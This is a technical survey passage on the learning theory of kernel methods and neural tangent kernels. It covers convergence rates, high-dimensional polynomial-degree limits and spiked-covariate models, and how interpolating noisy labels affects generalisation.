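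For targets outside the RKHS, where s < 1/2, the theory is nearly complete. *Towards Optimal Sobolev Norm Rates for the Vector-Valued Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2023) calls the optimal rate for the least smooth targets "a longstanding challenge". The unresolved range of s is narrow when b is close to 1. For b = 10/9, it can include only values below 0.05.

Finally, the same target can belong to an easy class under one kernel and a hard class under another. Li and colleagues give an example on the interval from 0 to 1, with uniformly distributed inputs and the target sin(2πx). The kernel min(x, x′) − xx′ has eigenfunctions √2 sin(jπx), and the kernel min(x, x′) has eigenfunctions √2 sin((j − ½)πx). Both kernels have b = 2. The target is an eigenfunction of min(x, x′) − xx′, so it satisfies the source condition for every s and allows a rate of n^(−1). Under min(x, x′), its coefficients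 fall only as j^(−2), because every eigenfunction has slope zero at x = 1, where the target has slope 2π. This limits s to 3/4 and the rate to n^(−0.75). Both rates are optimal for their classes, and at n = 10⁶ they differ by a factor of about 30.

### A measure that follows the target

The source condition summarises the alignment of target and kernel in one exponent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, argue that this can miss the true rate for a given target. Their alternative, the effective span dimension, is the smallest number r such that

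Σ cᵢ² over i > r ≤ rσ²/n,

where the cᵢ are the target's coefficients, listed in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Suppose one estimates the first r coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The left side is then the squared bias and the right side is the variance. At the best cutoff, the error of this estimator lies between (r − 1)σ²/n and 2rσ²/n. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do better than order rσ²/n in the worst case over all targets whose effective span dimension is at most r. This needs neither power-law eigenvalues nor a source condition. (They prove it for a simplified model in which one observes each coefficient with independent noise. For kernel regression with random inputs, σ² grows by the square of the target's largest value.)

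With eigenvalues i^(−b) and a source condition, r is at most of order n^(1/(2sb+1)), so the measure reproduces the classical rate. It can also be much smaller. In one of their examples the first coefficient is zero and the others satisfy

cᵢ₊₁² = σ²(i·e^(−i) − (i + 1)·e^(−(i+1))).

The squared coefficients after the r-th then telescope to a sum of σ²r·e^(−r). The defining condition becomes e^(−r) ≤ 1/n, or r ≥ ln n, and the error is of order σ²(ln n)/n. For n = 10⁶, that means 14 directions and an error of at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁵σ². The classical theory gives an error rate that is a power of n and always slower than this.

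This example is a fairly mild criticism of the source condition. The coefficients fall exponentially, so with power-law eigenvalues the target satisfies the source condition for every s, and the classical exponent can be as close to 1 as we like. The constant gets worse, however, because ‖G‖ grows with s. The sine example better shows the practical value of the effective span dimension. With σ = 1 and n = 10⁶, the dimension of sin(2πx) is 2 under the kernel min(x, x′) − xx′ and 23 under min(x, x′). We can calculate both numbers without assigning the target an exponent.

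The degrees of freedom depend only on the eigenvalues, so they do not reflect such differences. Suppose a target has ten equal non-zero coefficients whose squares sum to 1. If they belong to the first ten eigenfunctions, r is 10. If they belong to eigenfunctions 991 to 1,000, with the same σ and n, r is 1,000 and the error is a hundred times as large, although the degrees of freedom are the same.

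Huang and colleagues intend the measure mainly for kernels that change during training, whose eigenvalue decay is not known in advance. They study a model that learns the eigenvalues but keeps the eigenfunctions fixed, and prove that training can lower r, or at least not raise it, under detailed conditions on the target and the starting point. In simulations with 15 non-zero coefficients among 5,000, r fell during training when the eigenvalues started in a poor order and hardly changed when they started in the right one. A theorem for kernels whose eigenfunctions also change remains open. Computing the measure also requires the true coefficients, so it is easier to use for explaining an error than for predicting one from data.

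### Low-degree polynomials

A narrower class of targets can allow a faster rate. In *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, Yang and Li (2026) consider polynomials of degree at most q with a bounded RKHS norm, on inputs distributed uniformly over the sphere. Such a polynomial is a combination of r₀ spherical harmonics, where r₀ is of order d^q. No method can have a worst-case squared error below order r₀/n, which is roughly the error of estimating r₀ unknown coefficients from n noisy samples.

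Their two-layer ReLU network has one extra set of trainable weights, which act on features recording whether each neuron was active at initialisation. This gives twice the kernel of the network with biases, so it includes the missing odd degrees. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss uses the vector of training errors, but Yang and Li first project this vector onto the r₀ leading eigenvectors of K, so training never fits the labels along the other eigenvectors. After about n/d^q steps with a constant step size, the squared error is at most of order ln(4/p)·d^q/n, which matches the lower bound for any fixed failure probability p. The proof needs at least about d^(2q) samples and a width of order (n/d^q)^12.5 · d^2.5. To reach a small error ε, the method needs about d^q/ε samples, compared with d^q/ε² in an earlier result by Eshaan Nichani and colleagues.

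For quadratic targets in ten dimensions, r₀ is 1 + 10 + 54 = 65. At n = 10⁶, r₀/n is 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, hardly better than the 7 × 10⁻⁵ for the general class with s = 1. At n = 10⁹, it is 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the general class. Saturation keeps kernel ridge regression at n^(−0.69), but early-stopped gradient descent also comes close to 1/n in a fixed dimension, even without the projection. The projection mainly contributes an explicit and nearly optimal dependence on d. The width condition requires about 10⁵² neurons at n = 10⁶.

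Yang and Li describe their method as feature learning that goes beyond the usual kernel limit. This seems overstated, because the weights stay close to their initial values and the projection depends on the inputs and the assumed degree but not on the labels. In effect, the network computes the cutoff estimator from the previous subsection, with a cutoff that is supplied rather than learned.

When the degree is unknown, they train with successively lower degrees and stop when the training error jumps, a sign that the projection is removing part of the target. The guarantee assumes that every coefficient up to the true degree is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of its eigenvalue. A quadratic in ten dimensions must then have 65 non-zero coefficients, which excludes simple targets such as x₁² − x₂². As stated, the procedure also measures the training error against the noise-free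 target, which is unavailable when the labels are noisy.

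## High-dimensional inputs: what a kernel learns from a given sample

The rates in the previous section are for fixed d and growing n. Even at d = 100, the squared error falls as about n^(−0.5) for any target in the RKHS, but the constant in front of the rate depends on the target's norm, which usually grows with d. For example, when inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, x₁² averages 1/d, so the linear target √d·x₁ has mean square 1. Its squared norm under the two-layer ReLU kernel is about 4d.

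The error falls more slowly with n for targets outside the RKHS. For functions with r derivatives in d dimensions, the classical rate is n^(−2r/(2r+d)). With two derivatives and d = 100, this is n^(−1/26), so halving the error takes 2²⁶, or 67 million, times as many samples. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) point out that such rates guarantee a small error only when n is exponential in d, whereas machine learning typically has d of at least 100 and n between 10⁴ and 10⁸. They instead let n grow as a power of d and ask which part of a given target a kernel method can then learn.

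### One polynomial degree at a time

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere and n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that, as d grows, the test error of kernel ridge regression tends to the mean square of the difference between the target and its best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. In this limit, the method learns only that polynomial approximation.

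The exact conditions are mild.

- The sample size must exceed d^ℓ log d by a growing factor and stay below d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some δ > 0.
- The kernel must depend only on the inner product u = ⟨x, x′⟩ of the inputs (scaled to unit length), and its derivatives at u = 0 must be positive up to order ℓ. The bias-free ReLU kernel fails this from ℓ = 3 onwards because it lacks the odd powers.
- The constant added to the diagonal of K must stay below a fixed bound, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero. Label noise of fixed variance does not change the limit even then, for reasons that belong to the next section.

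A matching lower bound covers every function of the form Σᵢ aᵢk(·, xᵢ), even if someone who knows the target chooses the coefficients. It holds for each individual target, while the minimax bounds concern the worst target. It also holds for fully connected networks of any depth in the kernel regime, since their NTK depends only on u. In 100 dimensions, such a network can barely improve on always predicting zero for a pure cubic, such as x₁³ − 3x₁ on the sphere of radius √d, until n approaches a million.

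### Degree and norm

The eigenvalues of T explain the steps. Write the kernel as the power series Σⱼ cⱼuʲ. The term cⱼuʲ contributes cⱼ to k(x, x), and in high dimensions nearly all of that belongs to the spherical harmonics of degree j. There are about dʲ/j! of them, and by symmetry they share it equally. Each therefore has eigenvalue

Λⱼ ≈ j!·cⱼ/dʲ,

and a degree-j component with mean square 1 has a squared norm of 1/Λⱼ, which is of order dʲ.

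The power-series bound on monomials also leads to a required sample size of order d² for a quadratic. Under this bound, α⟨β, x⟩² has norm at most 6|α| when β is a unit vector, whatever the dimension. The norm of a unit-variance quadratic can still grow with d, because ⟨β, x⟩² has variance of about 2/d², so scaling it to unit variance takes α ≈ d/√2. The squared norm is then at most about 18d². Using the exact coefficient c₂ = 1/(2π) lowers this to πd², which equals 1/Λ₂. With this value, Liang and Recht's bound on the squared error, B²/(2n), drops below 1 only when n exceeds about 1.6d².

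A large norm only weakens an upper bound, though, and does not prove that the kernel fails. For that we can use the threshold ϑ of Jacot and colleagues, for which the predictor captures a fraction Λⱼ/(Λⱼ + ϑ) of a degree-j component. Without a penalty, ϑ solves n = tr T(T + ϑ)⁻¹. The harmonics of degree at most ℓ are far fewer than n, so they contribute little to the trace. The others have eigenvalues far below ϑ and contribute about C/ϑ, where C is the sum of their eigenvalues. Hence ϑ ≈ C/n, and

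fraction captured ≈ nΛⱼ/(nΛⱼ + C).

Since nΛⱼ is of order n/dʲ, this fraction is close to 1 for degrees up to ℓ and close to 0 above. Because C does not shrink as d grows, the degrees that the kernel cannot learn act as a built-in penalty. They also keep the smallest eigenvalue of K above roughly C, whereas for fixed d it tends to zero as n grows.

At realistic dimensions the steps are blurred. The table gives solutions of the threshold equation for d = 100, using the kernel of the two-layer ReLU network with biases and no penalty.

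| n | Degree 1 captured | Degree 2 captured | Degree 3 captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 8% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 56% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 94% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 49% |

Going from learning 8% of a quadratic to learning 94% takes a hundred times as much data, which is as large as the gap between one step and the next. The kernel learns the degrees in the order given by the theorem, but at d = 100 it starts learning each degree before it has finished the previous one.

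The lower bound follows from counting dimensions. The n functions k(·, xᵢ) span at most n dimensions, and they point in nearly random directions among the N harmonics of degree ℓ + 1, where N is of order d^(ℓ+1). So their best combination can capture only about a fraction n/N of the mean square of a degree-(ℓ + 1) component.

Width also limits the degree of polynomial a network can learn, even with unlimited data. A linearised two-layer network whose width m lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) can approximate polynomials of degree at most ℓ + 1. This is one degree more than the sample-size rule allows, because each neuron has d trainable weights. In Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, linearised networks did no better than a constant on the cubic Σᵢ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ).

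### Targets whose norm stays bounded

Some earlier theorems seem to contradict all this, because they prove that kernel regression succeeds as n and d grow together for any target whose RKHS norm stays bounded. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, show that this assumption is restrictive. For a family of kernels that includes exp(⟨x, x′⟩), any non-constant product of a few functions, each of a single coordinate, has a norm that tends to infinity with d. They also estimated the norm of the linear function x₁ from 7,500 random points in the cube [0, 1]^d and found that it grew with d under the Laplace kernel too.

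The theorems are therefore correct but cover few natural targets. A certificate with a fixed B is a reasonable assumption when d is fixed, but when we compare problems of different dimensions, B has to grow as a power of d, and the exponent measures the difficulty.

### Inputs with a few dominant directions

Kernel methods often do well on images, which have hundreds or thousands of pixels. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images with d = 784. Since 60,000 is about d^1.65, the theorem for uniform inputs would limit a kernel method to learning a linear function, yet kernel methods clearly beat linear methods on this dataset.

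Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021) explain this in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* with a model in which the inputs are far from uniform. In their *spiked-covariates model*, each input has a part inside a subspace of dimension d₀, much smaller than d, and a part outside it, each uniform on its own sphere. The variance per coordinate is ρ² ≥ 1 inside the subspace and 1 outside, and the target depends only on the part inside. Images loosely fit this model, because their low spatial frequencies carry most of the variation and most of the information about the label.

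The theorem keeps its form but replaces d with the effective input dimension

d_eff = max(d₀, d/ρ²).

If n lies between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns the target's part of degree at most ℓ and nothing above it.

The monomial bound shows where d_eff comes from, since it holds for any distribution on the sphere. The squared length of an input is about ρ²d₀ + (d − d₀). After we scale the input to length 1, a coordinate inside the subspace has variance 1/D, where

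D = d₀ + (d − d₀)/ρ².

D always lies between d_eff and 2d_eff. A quadratic in these coordinates must be scaled by a factor of order D to have unit variance, so its squared norm is of order D² rather than d².

For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the table gives the order of magnitude of the sample size, d_eff^ℓ, at which each degree ℓ becomes learnable.

| ρ² | d_eff | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
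| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 8 | 128 | 128 | 16,384 | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

At ρ² = 64 the kernel needs about as much data, in powers of d, as it would if the inputs contained only the subspace coordinates. Increasing ρ² further does not improve this scaling, because d₀ is then the larger of the two terms in D. These figures ignore constant factors, which can matter. At ρ² = 64 the two terms are almost equal, so D is 32 rather than 16, and the quadratic probably needs closer to 1,000 samples than 256.

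The theorem assumes an infinitely differentiable kernel, so as stated it doesn't cover the ReLU kernel, which has a kink at u = 1. However, the experiments all use ReLU networks.

### The synthetic experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the model with d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and values of ρ² from 1 to 512. The target was a sum of three pieces of equal size, of degrees 2, 3 and 4, with no linear part. For each ρ² they generated 2²⁰ (about a million) training samples and 10,000 test samples.

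One experiment compared trained two-layer networks with linearised ones of 5 to 10,000 neurons. It used all 2²⁰ samples so that the number of neurons, not the amount of data, would limit accuracy. The error of the linearised networks depended strongly on ρ². The curves for different ρ² nearly coincided when plotted against log(m·d_eff)/log(d_eff), which suggests that only about m·d_eff of the m·d trainable weights are useful. The trained networks had lower errors and were much less sensitive to ρ².

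Another experiment compared kernel ridge regression using the NTK with a trained network of 4,096 neurons, at sample sizes from 50 to 100,000. The kernel's error curves again nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff, and they crossed the error of the best degree-ℓ polynomial at roughly log n/log d_eff = ℓ. The raw dimension was 1,024 throughout, so this is good evidence that d_eff is the right measure of dimension.

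The theorem also gives predictions for 100,000 samples. For ρ² = 1, n is d_eff^1.66, which is enough only for a linear part that this target lacks, so the kernel should learn nothing. For ρ² = 8, n is d_eff^2.37, and the kernel should learn the quadratic piece, a third of the target. For ρ² = 64, n is d_eff^4.15, which is enough for all three pieces, but if we use D = 32 in place of d_eff, the exponent is only 3.3, which is too small for the quartic piece. We can't use the theorem to choose between these two predictions because it is only about powers of d.

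The trained network's error also rose as ρ² fell, though more slowly than the kernel's. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open why this happens. The theory does not explain it, because its result for networks concerns only how well the best choice of weights can approximate the target, which does not depend on ρ².

### Changing the frequencies of images

If the model describes images, destroying their low-dimensional structure should hurt kernel methods more than trained networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways, both starting by converting each image to spatial frequencies.

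For Fashion-MNIST they added Gaussian noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images. The untouched frequencies hold over 95% of the variation in the original images, so the noise mainly made the input distribution more even in all directions. Without noise, a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons, its linearised version, kernel ridge regression and a plain quadratic fit had similar accuracy, and only the linear fit was worse. The quadratic fit did as well as the kernel, which agrees with the theory and would put d_eff at about 245 (the square root of 60,000) or less. As the noise grew, the kernel methods lost accuracy quickly and the trained network lost less.

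They repeated the test on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cats, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. The network beat kernel ridge regression by 0.6 percentage points without noise, and by 4.5 points when the noise vector was three times as long as the image.

The opposite test replaced the low frequencies of each image with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The inputs varied as before, but only the remaining frequencies, which vary little, could carry information about the label. On Fashion-MNIST, the test compared fully connected networks of two and three layers with their kernels. On CIFAR-10, it compared Myrtle-5, a small convolutional network with 512 channels per layer, with its convolutional kernel. On the original images, the kernels performed almost as well as the networks. As the share of replaced frequencies grew, the kernels' performance fell much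 faster than the networks'.

This last test is more convincing than adding high-frequency noise, because replacing the low frequencies changes only which directions matter for the label, not the covariance of the inputs. Adding noise changes the covariance and also hides any information about the label in the high frequencies. When the low frequencies are replaced, the kernel's loss must therefore come mostly from poor alignment between the label and the high-variance directions, as the model predicts.

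### What the two models leave out

Uniform inputs have one level of variance and spiked inputs have two. Real images have a whole range of levels, and the label rarely depends on a flat subspace alone. Ghorbani and colleagues call their model highly stylised and suggest that a nonlinear description, such as sparsity in wavelets, would suit images better. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, make the further objection that data with several classes form a mixture of clusters, which neither model has. (Their own analysis concerns a network after one training step, not a kernel.)

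Later work has relaxed most of the assumptions about the inputs. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) treats general kernels as well as the sphere and the hypercube. Donhauser and colleagues allow any covariance matrix, provided the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates, or the projection of such inputs onto a sphere. They define d_eff as the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, which for spiked inputs is the quantity D above. When n = d_eff², their theorem limits the degree to 4 for inputs on a sphere and 8 otherwise, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem limits it to 2. But Donhauser and colleagues' theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth, and also kernels whose eigenvalues decay at very different rates, so a kernel with better eigenvalue decay is still subject to the limit.

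Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, study d-dimensional Gaussian inputs whose j-th coordinate has variance proportional to j^(−α). For α below 1, the effective input dimension is of order d^(1−α). They show that the kernel eigenvalue for a product of coordinates is of the same order as the product of their variances, so the number of samples needed to learn a target depends on which coordinates it uses. A quadratic in the first coordinate needs about d^(2(1−α)) samples, while a quadratic in the last needs about d², as it would with isotropic inputs.

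For d = 1,024 and α = 1/2, we can estimate the sample sizes by scaling the variances to sum to 1 and inverting their squares. Learning the first coordinate then takes about 3,900 samples, the last about 4 million, and any coordinate of a uniform input about 1 million. Wortsman and Loureiro call uniform variance the worst case, which is true of the power of d, but here the last coordinate takes about four times as many samples as it would with uniform variance. Their theorem on test error uses a kernel built directly from Hermite polynomials instead of one that depends on u.

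*Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) removes that substitution for polynomial kernels in u and obtains exact limits for the test error. The target's coefficients fall as j^(−ω) in each coordinate index j. When ω exceeds 1/2, the leading coordinates hold most of the target, and the kernel learns the degree-ℓ part from about d^(ℓ(1−α)) samples. For α = 1/4 and d = 1,024, it learns the quadratic part from about d^1.5, or 33,000, samples, compared with a million for uniform inputs. When ω is below 1/2, most of the target lies in the many trailing coordinates, and the sample size needed to learn each degree remains a whole power of d.

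For α above 1, d_eff no longer grows with d, and the results of the previous section apply again. Wortsman and Loureiro show that for a kernel that is a single power of u, the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), up to logarithms, so the decay exponent b equals α. Rizzi and colleagues recover the classical power-law rates in this case, provided the target's coefficients decay fast enough. Staircases and power laws are thus two regimes of one theory, and which one applies depends on how variance is spread in the inputs.

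Real images seem to follow the product rule for eigenvalues quite closely. Karkada and colleagues arrived at the same rule independently and used it to predict how many ImageNet samples a kernel needs to bring the error on a given polynomial below 0.5, including the constant factor. The prediction fails when the kernel is too narrow for the data. For the ReLU NTK, it also worsens when a few directions hold most of the variance, because input lengths then vary too much. Agreement was worse on the simpler MNIST digits than on CIFAR images, and worse still on tabular data, whose coordinates look less Gaussian.

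### Breaking the symmetry

The limits on degree arise because the kernel treats all directions alike. Donhauser and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this, one of which is to select features before fitting. On a housing dataset with 372 samples and 107 features, they added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, and the error of the Laplace kernel fell and then rose. Fitting with and without a penalty gave nearly the same error, so the rise probably came from the growing dimension rather than noise in the prices.

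The other way is to use a convolutional kernel, which takes account of pixel positions and is outside the scope of their theorem. They note that such kernels can do well on CIFAR-10, but Ghorbani and colleagues' convolutional kernel fell well behind the corresponding network once the low frequencies no longer predicted the label. Building the geometry of images into a kernel helps only to the extent that the label depends on the directions that the kernel weights most heavily.

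## Noisy labels: when the interpolating function has a large norm

When a network fits its labels exactly, the guarantees above need a norm that stays bounded as the sample grows. Random errors in the labels prevent this. As before, let yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + εᵢ, with a target f* of RKHS norm at most B and independent errors εᵢ of variance σ². Writing f* also for the vector of its values at the training inputs, and averaging over the errors, we get

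E yᵀK⁻¹y = f*ᵀK⁻¹f* + σ² tr K⁻¹.

The first term is at most B². The second comes from fitting the errors and is at least 2nσ², by the earlier calculation for random labels. In a fixed dimension, it grows faster than n.

### The cost of fitting the errors

Let D now be the dimension of the set that the inputs fill, so that D = d for a solid region and D = d − 1 for the unit sphere. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, show that for inputs in a cube, the RKHS of a deep ReLU network with biases consists of the functions with (D + 1)/2 square-integrable derivatives. We can use this to estimate the squared norm of a bump, a smooth function that equals 1 at one training input and falls to 0 within a distance r. Each derivative multiplies the bump's size by 1/r, so the square of its highest derivative is of order r^(−(D+1)). The bump occupies a volume of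 order r^D, so its squared norm is of order 1/r.

We can fit all the errors by placing a bump of height εᵢ at each xᵢ, narrow enough that no two overlap. Hou and colleagues give every bump the same radius, set by the closest pair of inputs. They use these bumps to prove that the smallest eigenvalue of K is within constant factors of the smallest distance between two inputs. For n random inputs that distance is about n^(−2/D), so the squared norm is at most of order n^(1+2/D).

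Most inputs are farther from their nearest neighbour than the closest pair are from each other, with a typical distance of about n^(−1/D). Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, and Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, scale each bump's radius to the distance from its input to the nearest neighbour. Each of the n bumps then adds about n^(1/D) to the squared norm, for a total of about n^(1+1/D).

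Bumps only bound the norm from above, but for inputs on a sphere a short argument gives the same order from below. The i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is 1/sᵢ², where sᵢ is the length of the part of k(·, xᵢ) orthogonal to the kernel functions at all other inputs. This length is at most the distance from k(·, xᵢ) to the kernel function at the nearest neighbour. If the neighbour is at a small angle θᵢ, the square of that distance is about θᵢ/π, and so

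tr K⁻¹ ≥ about Σᵢ π/θᵢ,

which is again of order n^(1+1/D). The exponent is the eigenvalue-decay exponent b = d/(d − 1) of the ReLU kernel.

On the ordinary sphere (D = 2), the sum is about 2.8n^1.5. Flipping 1% of ±1 labels at random amounts to noise of variance 0.04. The leading term of the generalisation bound, √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n), is then at least about 4.6 with 10,000 samples and about 15 with a million, so more data makes the bound worse. The growth, n^(1/(2D)), is much slower in high dimensions, but even there the leading term never falls below about 2σ.

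### Bad bounds and good predictions

A large norm makes the bound useless, but the interpolant may still predict well, as Belkin, Ma and Mandal pointed out in *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning*. Any function that fits noisy labels with a fixed margin has a Gaussian-kernel norm of at least A·exp(Bn^(1/d)), for some constants A and B, which is the near-exponential growth mentioned earlier. The norm must grow this fast because functions of norm at most R can match arbitrary signs on only about (ln R)^d points.

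In one experiment, two classes in 50 dimensions differed only in their first coordinate and were almost perfectly separable. Flipping labels so that the best possible error was 1% raised the interpolant's norm more than tenfold, yet its test error was also 1%. In a second experiment, the classes overlapped, with a best possible error of 15.9%, and the interpolant's test error stayed within 5% of the optimum even with added noise. On MNIST, interpolants still did well above chance with 80% of the training labels corrupted.

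We can learn little from the theorem in 50 dimensions, because n^(1/50) rises only from 1.15 to 1.32 as n grows from a thousand to a million samples. The measured norms are better evidence.

The Laplace kernel, which has the same RKHS as the ReLU NTK with biases, fits noise in far fewer passes through the data than the Gaussian kernel. On MNIST, it took 7 passes to fit random labels and 4 to fit the true ones, while the Gaussian kernel took 873 and 20.

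### Interpolants that fail in fixed dimension

In low dimensions the interpolant itself usually generalises poorly. The simplest case is the circle, where the squared norm of a rapidly varying function under the ReLU kernel with biases is close to π times the integral of its squared slope. With many evenly spaced inputs, the minimum-norm interpolant therefore nearly joins neighbouring labels by straight lines. Its error variance is σ² at a training input and σ²/2 halfway between two of them, and averages 2σ²/3 over the circle. Adding data doesn't change this average.

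The same thing happens in higher dimensions because a bump's squared norm depends on its radius. The minimum-norm interpolant fits each error with a bump whose squared norm is about n^(1/D), which corresponds to a radius of about n^(−1/D). Each bump covers a volume of about 1/n, so the n bumps together cover a fixed share of the space. Minimising the norm makes each bump as wide as its neighbours allow, which spreads the errors.

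Rakhlin and Zhai proved this for the Laplace kernel in any fixed odd dimension. They assume a data density bounded above and below on a ball, label errors of ±1 and a smooth target that is not identically zero. With high probability, the squared error stays above a positive constant for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data. A wide kernel spreads the label errors as just described, while a very narrow one produces a function that is nearly zero between the training inputs and so misses the target.

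Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, removed the restriction to odd dimensions and allowed other kernels whose RKHS requires between D/2 and 3D/4 derivatives. This includes the Laplace kernel for D > 2. The proof discards a small share of the inputs so that the rest are well separated, which controls most eigenvalues of K at once. This method cannot handle kernels that require D derivatives or more, because the few closest pairs of inputs then dominate the norm. Buchholz conjectures that these smoother kernels fail too. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proves that a class of translation-invariant kernels fails at any width, but for fixed rather than random inputs.

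Unlike these theorems, the result of Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* covers the NTK on a sphere, for uniformly distributed inputs. The variance of kernel ridge regression can only rise as the penalty λ falls. They show that it is about σ²λ^(−1/b)/n for penalties down to almost n^(−b), where it is nearly σ². The interpolant's expected squared error is therefore at least of order σ²n^(−ε) for every ε > 0, once n is large enough. This rules out any power-law rate but, as they acknowledge, still allows an error that shrinks like 1/ln n.

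Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, drops a continuity assumption made in earlier work and measures the error in norms between the root mean square and the RKHS norm. If the squared norm weights each squared coefficient by λᵢ^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the squared error grows at least as fast as n^(ab−ε). As a approaches 1, this rate approaches n^b, the rate at which the squared RKHS norm grows.

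Karhadkar and colleagues prove a constant lower bound on the error that also covers functions whose norm is only close to the minimum. Since Hou and colleagues show that the NTK norm and the corresponding derivative norm agree up to constant factors, the result should apply to NTK interpolants in solid regions of odd dimension 3 or more. If the norm is A times the minimum, the lower bound is of order A^(−2D), where D is the dimension. In three dimensions, a function with twice the minimum norm has a lower bound 1/64 as large, so a larger norm can allow better predictions in this setting. The factor of 64 matches the effect of the norm on the bumps, since doubling the norm makes each bump a quarter as wide and therefore 1/64 of the volume.

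### The built-in ridge penalty in high dimension

High-dimensional kernels produce narrow bumps without any adjustment. Take inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, with n well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and split the kernel into the part from polynomials of degree at most ℓ and the part from higher degrees. For two different inputs the high-degree part is nearly zero. For identical inputs it equals C, the sum of the eigenvalues that the kernel cannot yet learn. Hence

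K ≈ K_low + C·I,

where K_low is the kernel matrix of the low-degree part. Interpolating with the full kernel means solving (K_low + C·I)α = y, which is kernel ridge regression with the low-degree kernel and a penalty λ = C/n. The resulting function is

f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k_low(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ αᵢ k_high(x, xᵢ).

The first sum is the smooth ridge fit. The second is close to Cαᵢ at xᵢ, which is the label minus the ridge fit's value there, and close to zero at a new input. So the interpolant follows the ridge fit almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training input. Tengyuan Liang and Alexander Rakhlin analysed this effect for n proportional to d, and Rakhlin and Zhai chose their title to mark the contrast.

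We can use the threshold ϑ of Jacot and colleagues to calculate how much harm the label errors still do. Without a penalty, tr K⁻¹ is about 1/ϑ, so the errors add about σ²/ϑ to the squared norm. They also add (dϑ/dλ − 1)σ² to the squared error in predicting the target. The table gives both quantities for the ReLU kernel with biases at d = 100.

| n | Squared norm due to errors | Leading term of the bound | Added squared error |
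|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,500σ² | 3.3σ | 0.13σ² |
| 10,000 | 78,000σ² | 4.0σ | 0.20σ² |
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁶σ² | 4.6σ | 0.06σ² |

The norm grows throughout and the bound slowly gets worse, but the added error stays small. A small norm is therefore sufficient for good predictions but not necessary. The added error peaks near n = 10,000 because at that sample size the kernel is partway through learning the 5,049 harmonics of degree 2, and it fits noise along them as well.

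High dimension helps only for some targets and sample sizes. *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) shows when interpolation is optimal, when it converges but does worse than a tuned penalty, and when it fails to converge.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic interpolation

In 2022, Neil Mallinar and colleagues proposed calling interpolation *benign* if the test error tends to the best possible value as n grows, *tempered* if it tends to a larger finite value, and *catastrophic* if the error grows without limit. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is tempered, and its error rate tends to at most twice the best possible.

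Which case applies depends largely on how fast the eigenvalues decay. If they fall as i^(−b), the degrees of freedom at threshold ϑ are proportional to ϑ^(−1/b), and differentiating the equation for ϑ at λ = 0 gives dϑ/dλ = b. The squared error on noisy test labels tends to bσ², where σ² is the best possible. For the ReLU NTK, b = 1 + 1/D, so fitting the label noise exactly adds about σ²/D. This estimate treats the kernel's features as random, and on the circle it gives an added error of σ² instead of the 2σ²/3 calculated above.

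ReLU interpolation in fixed dimension is thus tempered, and the added error is mild if the noise is small or D is large. The added error vanishes in the benign limit, as b approaches 1. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, so b is effectively infinite and the formula predicts catastrophic overfitting. Belkin and colleagues' good results with Gaussian kernels don't contradict this, because the prediction is for fixed d as n tends to infinity, and no realistic sample in 50 dimensions comes near that limit.

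### Spiked kernels

If narrow spikes are what makes interpolation harmless, one can build them into the kernel in any dimension. Moritz Haas and colleagues did this in 2023. Hou and colleagues give a version for the NTK:

kₙ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + n^(−1/5) exp(−‖x − x′‖/n^(−3/D)).

The added term has width n^(−3/D), which is far smaller than the distance between the closest inputs. On the training sample, the term therefore adds almost exactly n^(−1/5) to the diagonal of K and nothing elsewhere, as a ridge penalty would. At a new input the term is almost always negligible, so the predictions are those of ridge regression, although the function passes through every label.

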